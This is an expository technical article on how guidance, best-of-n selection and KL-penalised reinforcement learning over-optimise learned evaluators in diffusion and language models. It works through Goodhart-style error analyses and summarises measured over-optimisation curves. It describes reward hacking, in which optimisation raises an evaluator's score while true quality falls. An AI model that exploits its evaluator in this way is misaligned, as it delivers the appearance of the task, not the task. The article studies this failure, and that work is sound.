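# Optimising generated samples against a learned evaluator: how its errors degrade guided sampling and why they are hard to correct

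## How a learned evaluator steers a generative model

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as images, molecules, protein sequences or text. By default, it produces outputs typical of its training data. Users usually want something narrower, such as a protein that binds a given target or a picture that people like. One way to get this is to steer the model while it generates. A second learned model, the evaluator, scores each candidate output, and the sampling procedure favours outputs with high scores. Methods that do this by changing the individual sampling steps, without retraining the generative model, are called guidance.

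The evaluator stands in for the true objective, which only an experiment, an exact simulation or a human judgement can measure. In protein design, the connection between the two can be loose. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that designers ideally train the evaluator on sequences paired with laboratory measurements. Such datasets are often small, so designers add features from large pretrained models. Where no measurements exist, they use the output of a structure predictor such as AlphaFold directly. Some objectives need no learned evaluator because chemistry software computes them from a fixed rule. When the evaluator is learned, strong steering can raise its score while the true objective stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking in many papers.

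### Noising, denoising and the score

Most work on guidance concerns diffusion models, which learn to generate by learning to remove noise. Take a clean sample $x_0$ from the training data and mix it with Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + \sigma_t z, \qquad z \sim N(0, I).$$

The index $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to $T$ (almost pure noise). As $t$ rises, $a_t$ shrinks towards 0 and $\sigma_t$ grows. In the common variance-preserving schedule, $a_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$. At $t = T$, $x_T$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, which is easy to sample from.

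Generation runs the other way, and for that the sampler needs the score function, $\nabla \log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the density of noisy samples at level $t$. This gradient of the log density is an arrow at each point $x$, directed to where noisy samples lie more densely. (The word is unlucky here, since the evaluator also gives scores. "The score function" below always means the gradient, and "the evaluator's score" the number that the evaluator assigns.) Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, a set of lecture notes, derives the identity that ties the score function to denoising:

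$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = \frac{a_t\,\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t = x] - x}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The expectation on the right is the average of all the clean samples that could have produced the noisy $x$, weighted by how plausible each one is. This average is the best denoised guess, so the score function can be computed from it and vice versa. The identity also explains why a network can learn the score function. The trainer adds the noise and so knows $z$. A network that minimises its squared error against $-z/\sigma_t$, over many samples and noise levels, approaches the score function, and training it doesn't require a formula for the density of photographs.

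To generate, the sampler draws pure noise and takes many small steps back towards $t = 0$. For a variance-preserving schedule of constant rate, one step of length $\delta$ is

$$x \leftarrow x + \delta\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x + \nabla \log p_t(x)\right) + \sqrt{\delta}\,z.$$

The term $\tfrac{1}{2}x$ undoes the shrinking by $a_t$, the score function pulls the sample towards likelier regions, and the fresh noise keeps the samples properly spread out. With an exact score function and tiny steps, the finished samples follow the data distribution. A deterministic version that halves the score term and adds no fresh noise passes through the same distributions. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as coarse-to-fine refinement. This makes steering possible, because a small extra push at every step can redirect a sample while its details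 are still open.

### The tilted distribution

Call the model before any steering the base model, and write $p(x_0)$ for the distribution of its clean samples. Let $r(x_0)$ be the evaluator's score. Guidance usually aims at the tilted distribution

$$p_\lambda(x_0) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda}\, p(x_0)\, e^{\lambda r(x_0)},$$

where $Z_\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one and $\lambda \geq 0$ is the guidance strength. If the base model produces two samples equally often and their evaluator scores differ by one point, the tilted distribution contains the better-scored one $e^\lambda$ times as often: about 7 times at $\lambda = 2$ and about 148 times at $\lambda = 5$. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives back the base model. At the other end, as *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) notes, the distribution concentrates on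 the evaluator's maximisers within the support of the base model. An output that the base model can never produce stays impossible at any strength. This protects less than it seems to, because a base model that spreads a sliver of probability over nearly everything rules out nearly nothing.

Why this formula and not some other way of favouring high scores? The answer needs the KL divergence, a measure of how far a distribution $q$ has moved from the base model:

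$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{q(x_0)}{p(x_0)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as $q$ puts samples where $p$ rarely does. The tilted distribution is the unique maximiser, over all distributions $q$, of

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r(x_0)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

Lu proves it in a few lines. Substituting the definition of $p_\lambda$ into $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\lambda)$ gives

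$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \log Z_\lambda,$$

and after rearranging and dividing by $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z_\lambda - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\lambda).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive and is zero only at $q = p_\lambda$, so $p_\lambda$ is the unique maximiser. Tilting therefore gives the highest expected evaluator score for a given departure from the base model, with $1/\lambda$ as the penalty per unit of departure. The derivation does not involve the true objective.

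Generating images of a requested class fits the same formula. Suppose the user wants class $y$ and the evaluator is a classifier, with $r(x_0) = \log p(y \mid x_0)$. By Bayes' rule, the tilted distribution at $\lambda = 1$ is exactly the distribution of images in class $y$, so a correct classifier cannot be over-optimised at that strength. Users often set $\lambda$ above 1 because this makes the class more pronounced, although it also reduces variety.

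### Ways to reach the target

The crudest method is best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ samples from the base model and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. It needs no gradients or access to the model's internals. Papers commonly give its KL divergence from the base model as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly with $n$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) reported that the exact value can be far from this. For instance, if the base model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$ for any $n$. Best-of-$n$ also does not, in general, produce the tilted distribution. In a toy case with three possible outputs, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) found that its trade-off between score and divergence was clearly worse than the best possible until $n$ reached about 50.

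Gradient guidance intervenes earlier, adding a vector that points towards higher evaluator scores to the score function at every denoising step. The exact form of this guidance term is the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t]$, but it requires averaging over every clean sample that the partly denoised one could become, which nobody can do for a realistic model. Practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate this term. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) cites proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic evaluators, so an efficient general method is unlikely to be found.

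Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead of its sampling steps. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally leads to the same tilted distribution.

Classifier-free guidance, introduced in 2021, uses no separate evaluator, so the sampler has no outside model whose mistakes it could exploit. The trainer gives a single network the condition, such as a class label or caption, but blanks it out at random, typically one time in ten, so that the network learns the score function with and without it. At sampling time, the difference between the two scores is multiplied by a chosen strength and used as the guidance term. The method still does not sample from the tilted distribution at any positive strength other than 1, because, as Lu explains, raising the noisy likelihood to a power is not the same as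 raising the clean likelihood to that power and then averaging.

### Three kinds of error

Samples that score well and turn out badly may have any of three causes, and the causes call for different repairs.

Evaluator error means that $r(x_0)$ gives wrong scores to finished, clean samples. The tilted distribution is then the wrong target, even for a perfect sampler, and extra computation does not help. Lu describes particle methods, which run many samples in parallel and reweight them along the way to correct errors in an approximate guidance term. Adding particles reduces the variance of that correction but does not change the target. When the evaluator is wrong, a better sampler may even do harm by following it more closely.

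Guidance error arises at the noisy steps, where the sampler may add the wrong vector to a half-denoised sample even if the evaluator is right about every clean one. Accurate probabilities do not guarantee accurate gradients. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) construct classifiers whose predicted probabilities converge to the correct ones while the error of their gradients grows without bound. They add tiny, very rapid ripples to the true probabilities, which hardly changes the values but makes the gradients very inaccurate.

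Base-model error comes from the generative model itself. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) distinguishes two sources, approximation error in the learned score function and numerical error from sampling in a finite number of steps. Tilting reweights the distribution the base model actually has, including its errors.

Researchers disagree about which of these causes most of the damage seen in practice. Dandapanthula and Boffi report that earlier work blamed the complexity of neural evaluators or biases in how generative models train. They reproduce the usual symptoms with a Gaussian base model and a simple quadratic evaluator that is known exactly, which leaves a badly estimated guidance term as the only explanation. Their result shows that guidance error can be enough to cause the symptoms, but it does not rule out a contribution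 from the evaluators in ordinary use, which are neither quadratic nor exact.

### A worked example in one dimension

An example that can be solved by hand isolates evaluator error. Let the base model be the standard normal distribution $N(0,1)$, the evaluator be $r(x) = x$, and the true objective be $x - 0.1x^2$. The true objective rises until $x = 5$, then falls, and is negative beyond $x = 10$. The evaluator captures the rise but misses the fall, so its score keeps increasing with $x$.

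Multiplying the base density by $e^{\lambda x}$ gives $e^{-x^2/2 + \lambda x}$, which is the density of $N(\lambda, 1)$ up to a constant. Guidance therefore shifts the mean by $\lambda$ and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL divergence between the guided and base distributions is $\lambda^2/2$. The average evaluator score rises from 0 to $\lambda$, and the average true objective goes from $-0.1$ to $\lambda - 0.1(\lambda^2 + 1)$, a gain of $\lambda - 0.1\lambda^2$.

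| Guidance strength λ | KL divergence | Gain reported by the evaluator | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 12 | −2.4 |

Increasing $\lambda$ up to 5 improves the samples, with diminishing returns. Between 5 and 10 the gain shrinks to zero, and past 10 the samples are worse than unsteered ones, yet the evaluator's score rises at a constant rate throughout. If the evaluator had matched the true objective, tilting at $\lambda = 12$ would have produced a true gain of about 2.35. The actual change is −2.4, entirely because the evaluator omits the term $0.1x^2$.

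Routine validation would probably have missed the evaluator's error, because the evaluator and the true objective have a correlation of 0.99 on samples from the base model, where nearly all values lie between −3 and 3.

This rise and fall is a common pattern. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for a broad family of methods, including best-of-$n$ and exponential tilting, the average true reward changes direction at most once as the strength grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and non-negative. The example's reward, $x - 0.1x^2$, is neither, but its average also changes direction only once, at $\lambda = 5$. Finding that point requires measuring the true objective, because the evaluator's scores don't show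 where it is.

The same example can illustrate the other two errors. With the variance-preserving schedule, the exact guidance term is $\lambda a_t$, which is small at high noise and rises to $\lambda$ as the sample becomes clean. Applying the evaluator directly to the noisy sample $x_t$ instead gives a constant term of $\lambda$ at every step. The sampler that adds fresh noise then ends at $N(2\lambda, 1)$ instead of $N(\lambda, 1)$. At $\lambda = 5$, the best setting under exact guidance, the samples centre on 10 and the true gain is zero. Lai and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond Gaussians. Adding the gradient of a ready-made loss in this way almost never brings the deterministic sampler to the intended tilted distribution, even with an exact score function and an exact solver.

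To illustrate base-model error, suppose the learned base has variance 1.1 while the data have variance 1. Tilting now gives $N(1.1\lambda, 1.1)$. The variance error doesn't change the mean of unsteered samples, but it shifts the mean of steered samples by $0.1\lambda$. At $\lambda = 5$ the error barely lowers the true gain, but at $\lambda = 12$ it lowers the gain from −2.4 to about −4.2.

Best-of-$n$ would hardly cause problems here because it optimises the evaluator's score too weakly. It needs 27 draws per sample kept to reach an average score of 2, about two million to reach 5, and more than $10^{22}$ to reach 10, where the true gain has vanished. With gradient guidance, going from 2 to 12 only requires changing one number in the code.

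## Why choosing high scores also chooses the evaluator's mistakes

Best-of-$n$ was nearly harmless in that example because the evaluator was close to right about every sample that the base model commonly produces. Most learned evaluators also misjudge ordinary samples, overrating some and underrating others. These errors may well average out to zero over everything the base model produces, but the top scorers are overrated on average. A sample that comes first out of a thousand usually does so partly because it is good and partly because the evaluator overrates it.

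### Score as value plus error

The simplest model of this splits the evaluator's score into two parts,

$$r = v + \varepsilon,$$

where $v$ is the sample's value under the true objective and $\varepsilon$ is an error that is statistically independent of $v$. Let both be standard normal. The score then has variance 2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 scores averages $3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6$. Value and error enter the sum in the same way, so each supplies half of the winning score: about 2.3 is real and about 2.3 is error.

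Other error sizes give the following results for the best of 1,000.

| Standard deviation of the error | Winning score | Value of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

Noisier evaluators select worse samples but give them higher scores. Someone who compared these evaluators by the scores of the samples they selected would therefore choose the worst evaluator.

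Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. With both averages at zero, the expected value of a sample that scores $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

They call the shortfall "regressional Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and "regressional" refers to regression towards the mean. The fraction in the formula doesn't depend on $r$, so selecting for higher scores keeps improving the samples, at a constant but reduced rate.

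Under guidance, if value and error are independent, the factor $e^{\lambda r}$ in the tilted distribution splits into $e^{\lambda v}$ and $e^{\lambda \varepsilon}$, so the values follow exactly the distribution that a perfect evaluator would give at the same $\lambda$. But the KL divergence from the base model is larger, because the errors shift too. With standard normal value and error, the average value rises by $\lambda$, the average score rises by $2\lambda$, and the divergence is $\lambda^2$ instead of $\lambda^2/2$. For a given divergence, the gain in value is therefore smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, as in the table.

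### Light and heavy tails

That fairly mild result depends on the normal distribution, which is light-tailed and makes large errors extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-ct}$ for every $c > 0$. Financial returns are a standard example.

The online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why it matters whether the value and error distributions have heavy tails. Suppose a sample's score of 10 is the sum of its true value and an independent evaluator error. If both are standard normal, the most likely split is 5 from each, with a density proportional to $e^{-25}$, compared with $e^{-50}$ for 10 from one and 0 from the other. High-scoring samples therefore contain a good deal of real value. If both instead have heavy-tailed densities proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, the even split has a density proportional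 to $e^{-4.5}$, compared with $e^{-3.2}$ for 10 and 0, so a high score usually comes almost entirely from one source. If the error has even a moderately heavier tail than the value, that source is nearly always the error.

A hypothetical evaluator illustrates the effect on best-of-$n$. The samples' true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator scores them exactly, except that it adds a bonus of up to 1,000 points to one sample in 10,000, chosen at random.

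| Samples drawn | Chance that at least one has a bonus | Average value of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

The gain rises, peaks near 1,000 draws and then disappears, because the winner is now simply the sample with the largest bonus. A validation set would give little warning. Nine in ten sets of 1,000 samples would contain no bonus at all, and on those sets the evaluator would look perfect. (The bonus has a maximum, so it isn't heavy-tailed by the formal definition, but over this range of $n$ it acts as if it were.)

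Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general statement for a slightly different kind of selection, which keeps every sample whose score exceeds a threshold $t$. They assume that the error is independent of the value and subexponential. This is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them nearly always accounts for it. They also assume that the tail of the value is lighter than the tail of the error by somewhat more than a factor of $t$. Under these assumptions, the average value of the selected samples returns to the base model's average as $t$ grows, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. If instead the tail of the error falls faster than every exponential, as a normal tail does, and the value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected samples grows without bound.

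### Why an actual decline needs dependent error

"Catastrophic" here means that selection doesn't improve the average value of the samples. If the error is independent of the value, selection can't lower that average either. For any fixed error $\varepsilon$, a sample passes the threshold $t$ only if its value is at least $t - \varepsilon$, and requiring a value to exceed some bound never lowers its average. This holds for every possible error, so it also holds on average over all of them. The same argument applies to best-of-$n$, with the highest score among the other samples as the threshold.

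Selected samples can therefore be worse than unselected ones only if the evaluator's error varies from sample to sample. An evaluator with such errors can still be right on average. Suppose that half of the base model's outputs have value 1 and half have value −1. The evaluator scores every good output correctly but gives each bad output an error of +3 or −3 with equal probability. Bad outputs therefore score 2 or −4, which average to their correct value of −1. A single draw has an average value of 0. The highest-scoring of 4 draws has an average value of −0.37, and the highest-scoring of 10 has an average value of −0.89, because almost any batch of 10 contains a bad output with a score of 2, higher than the score of any good output.

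Kwa and colleagues give a stranger example, in which making an evaluator more accurate removes most of the benefit of selection. Suppose that values are standard normal and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation 2. Samples with a given score then have an average value of one fifth of that score, so the gain in value grows without limit as selection becomes stricter. If the error is removed from every sample whose value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, the evaluator is still right on average at every value, and it is exactly right about all the best samples. But the gain now stops growing, because a score of 10 requires either a sample of value 10 or a mediocre one with an error of about 9, and mediocre samples with such errors are vastly more common. Kwa and colleagues state that the average value of the selected samples tends to 0, but working the example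 through gives 1, the upper edge of the range where errors occur.

Real errors are probably not independent of value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which discusses rating research plans, concedes that more complicated plans probably vary more in quality and are also harder to judge. In the first section's worked example, the evaluator's error is $0.1x^2$, so it depends entirely on where the sample lies and grows fastest in the direction of steering.

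### What a KL penalty can guarantee

Developers who train language models against a learned evaluator usually subtract from its score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model, hoping that a model close to the base will stay where the evaluator is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence does not guarantee this when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores under the base model, there are other distributions with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base.

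Their construction moves a tiny amount of probability to outputs with very large errors. Suppose errors exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and we change the base model so that one sample in 10,000 comes from the outputs with errors above 100,000, leaving the rest alone. The average score rises by at least 10. Moving a share $\alpha$ of the samples into a region where the base model puts probability $q$ gives a KL divergence of roughly $\alpha \log(\alpha/q)$, which here is about 0.0025 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). With standard normal errors, raising the average by 10 would take at least 50 nats. The average value in the modified model is unchanged, because the errors are independent of the value.

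The formula for the tilted distribution also fails when the error is heavy-tailed, because its normalising constant contains the average of $e^{\lambda\varepsilon}$, which is then infinite at every positive guidance strength. A real model has finitely many outputs, so its tilted distribution exists, but the outputs with the largest errors dominate it.

When the tails are light, limiting the KL divergence also limits how far the average score can rise, and the possible rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of value, and value is light-tailed with no upper limit, the optimal model under a KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high value as the penalty weakens.

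Neither result establishes what training will do. Under the heavy-tailed theorem, bad low-divergence models exist, but an optimiser might never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow without limit, possibly along with true value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as some implementations do. Once the average score is already large, the easiest way to raise it further under that constraint is to make rare, overrated outputs more extreme and let the ordinary ones get worse. Capping the score would remove the heavy tail, but it would also distort the objective wherever true value is itself heavy-tailed, as it is for a trading program that must account for rare, enormous losses.

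Evaluator errors looked light-tailed when Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, as evaluators of text are usually called. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave scores that were close to normally distributed to 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. To produce the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of its outputs, a chat model would have to move far from its base, by more than 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only 0.03 at most. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the models date from 2023.

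Light tails and independence together predict that value keeps rising with optimisation. Measured curves show it falling.

### The measured curves

Tracing such a curve requires many judgements of the true objective at every level of optimisation, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and treated its score as the true objective. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs from a smaller language model. They used 90,000 of these labels to train evaluators of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the language model's answers against each evaluator and measured the gold score throughout. They did this with both best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights over many rounds so that its answers score higher.

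In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of optimisation, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants differ between the two methods and between evaluators. A larger $\alpha$ makes the initial gain faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decline start earlier. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying various forms and keeping the ones that fitted, rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it still held when they later extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10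 nats.

The example of the first section has exactly this best-of-$n$ form. Its true gain was $\lambda - 0.1\lambda^2$ at a divergence of $\lambda^2/2$. Substituting $\lambda = \sqrt{2}\,d$ gives

$$d\,(1.41 - 0.2\,d),$$

so $\alpha = \sqrt{2}$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The peak is at $d \approx 3.5$, which is $\lambda = 5$ again, and the gain there is 2.5. In the example one can see where each constant comes from: $\alpha$ from the part of the objective that the evaluator captures and $\beta$ from the quadratic term that it omits. The example uses exact tilting, not best-of-$n$, and a match in shape doesn't prove that language evaluators fail for the same reason. It does show that a simple, smooth omission is enough to produce the measured curve.

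Gao and colleagues interpret their constants similarly. They attribute the gap between the initial slopes of the evaluator's score and the gold score to independent noise. Such noise never makes the gold score fall, so they attribute $\beta$ mainly to answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the evaluator may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also conclude that the decline comes from dependence between error and value, though they don't rule out that the OpenAI evaluators had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

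Selection on a single prompt is more erratic than the averages show. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, an evaluator with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, with an evaluator score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At 100 samples, the top answer was about tornadoes, with an evaluator score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. It was still the top answer at 1,000 samples. At 30,000, the top answer was a description of potholes, which had a slightly higher gold score than "A sponge".

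Larger evaluators were safer to optimise against. With the training data held constant, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the evaluator grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ worked for all evaluator sizes, so size affected only how late and how high the gold score peaked. The size of the language model being optimised mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the evaluator's score and the gold score was nearly the same.

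In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty made reinforcement learning settle at a smaller divergence but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. Stopping the unpenalised run early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings, and they advise against using divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. When the gold score was plotted against the evaluator's score, however, the two methods looked similar, with a somewhat higher peak for reinforcement learning.

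These experiments used language models from the GPT-3 generation and measured the gap between the evaluator and a gold model trained on human preferences. The gold model has its own faults, and an evaluator trained on its labels can learn them. If optimisation exploited a shared fault, the result would count as success, so the curves may understate the problem.

### How far a given amount of data can carry the optimisation

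Evaluators also improved with more training data, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the improvement. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, evaluators of every size were hardly better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) address this gap by studying how much true gain $M$ comparisons can support and how large the KL budget $K$ should be for a given $M$.

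Their deliberately simple setup has a large stock of possible responses, whose true values are independent normal draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability $p$. The training data consist of $M$ pairs of responses, with the better response in each pair labelled. A base model picks an admissible response without using the values. A steered model also picks an admissible response, but it can use the labels and may diverge from the base model by at most $K$ on average. Its gain is the average value of its picks minus $\mu$.

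Two separate limits apply to that gain. The divergence limit follows from the identity behind the tilted distribution in the first section, which implies that for any $t > 0$

$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{t(v-\mu)}\right] \;\leq\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The average in the middle is over the base model's samples. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the best of 1,000 draws, with a divergence of 5.9 nats and $\sigma = 1$, the upper bound on the gain is 3.4, and the actual gain with a perfect evaluator is 3.2.

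The data limit comes from counting. A set of $M$ pairs mentions at most $2M$ responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. All the gain has to come from the responses in the data that the prompt admits, about $2pM$ of them at most, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. Combining the two limits gives

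$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The bound holds for any way of using the labels, and Aouad and colleagues show that one can come close to it. They choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and yields a full ranking. For each prompt, they draw about $e^K$ of the admissible responses at random and take the highest-ranked, which is best-of-$n$ with $n \approx e^K$. The gain has the same form as the bound, with $p\sqrt{2M}$ in place of $1 + 2pM$. For large budgets, the square root roughly halves the logarithm, so the two differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$. If the labels are noisy, the ranking uses the share of comparisons each response wins, and the same law holds with a different constant.

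The achievable gain is therefore $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, up to constants. A divergence budget much below $\log M$ leaves information in the labels unused, and a budget much above it adds no further gain. Because nobody has measured $p$, the law gives only how the budget should grow with the data, not its actual value.

The theory predicts a plateau and does not explain why the measured curves fall. Its evaluator assigns each response the expected value given the labels, so a response the data contain no information about gets exactly the average score, which leaves nothing to exploit. Trained networks instead extrapolate to unfamiliar responses and sometimes give them high scores.

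The experiments repeat the gold-model design with larger and more recent models. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward supplied the labels, and the evaluators were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, recorded the average gold score of best-of-$n$ for many values of $n$, and kept the highest average.

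For the smallest evaluator, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain across ten values of $M$. A curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. Replacing best-of-$n$ with exponential tilting made almost no difference. Random label noise that reversed about a third of the labels lowered the fit to about 95 or 96%.

The growth seems to be logarithmic in some form, but the square root is less certain. For the smallest evaluator, a curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and the statistical test found no clear difference between the two forms. The test favoured the square root for the larger evaluators trained on clean labels. Over this range $\sqrt{\log M}$ only goes from 2.5 to 3.6, which is so short that almost all gently bending curves look alike. The law's fit is also a little surprising, because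 the proof concerns choices among responses that appear in the data, while the experiment scores new responses to new prompts, and the gold scores for individual prompts were visibly skewed rather than normal.

If the law holds, adding data soon becomes an inefficient way to increase the gain. While data is the limit, the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling $\log M$, and $4\log M = \log M^4$, so it takes about $M^4$ comparisons. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, that is a trillion. While divergence is the limit, doubling the gain from best-of-$n$ similarly takes about $n^4$ draws, because its divergence grows like $\log n$.

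The fourth-power law does not hold exactly for the fitted curves, because they include an intercept $a$ that the theory lacks. If $a$ is negative, as it would be if evaluators trained on very little data were useless, the first doublings of the gain need far fewer comparisons. For example, if the gain were zero at 600 comparisons, it would double between 10,000 and about 280,000, a 28-fold increase, whereas the law without an intercept requires $10^{16}$. The fourth power becomes a good approximation only once the gain is large. Reaching the measured peaks also requires knowing where to stop, since Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find the best $n$ for each evaluator.

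### Selecting images

In image generation, the same selection improves one quality while worsening another. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, used FLUX.1-dev to generate about 96 images for each of 200 prompts and kept the one that a chosen scorer ranked highest. One scorer predicts how people rate visual quality from the image alone. Another, CLIPScore, measures how well the image matches the prompt.

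| Selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Grade from a general-purpose model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.2 |

Selecting on either score lowered the other. On a second benchmark, which checks whether images follow detailed prompts, selection by aesthetic score lowered five of six measures. The texture score fell most, from 0.63 to 0.58, and only spatial relations improved. Searches that refine a few candidates step by step raised the target score a little less and in some cases lowered the other slightly less.

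These losses are small, and the last column, Gemini 1.5 Flash's grade for accuracy, originality, visual quality and two other aspects, rose in both cases. By that broader measure, selecting with a narrow scorer still helped. Ma and colleagues point out that all the selected images come from the unmodified base model, which limits how bad they can get. The results deteriorated more clearly when they selected images of a requested class by a classifier's confidence. As they searched more candidates, a classifier recognised the selected images more confidently, but the images also became more alike, because a score for single images doesn't measure variety.

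An evaluator used to select samples also can't reliably measure how good the selected samples are. *Flash-BoN* (2026) shows images selected by the scorer ImageReward that look good only when ImageReward also evaluates them. Using a different scorer doesn't fully solve this if it makes similar mistakes. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to pick the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. He compared the picks with single images from a version of the model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. People who didn't know which method produced each image judged the picks correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the fine-tuned model's images. A second vision-language model, from a different family, found no difference because it accepted more of the first one's mistakes. An object detector of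 the same kind as the fine-tuning reward erred the other way, measuring a gap almost twice as large as people did.

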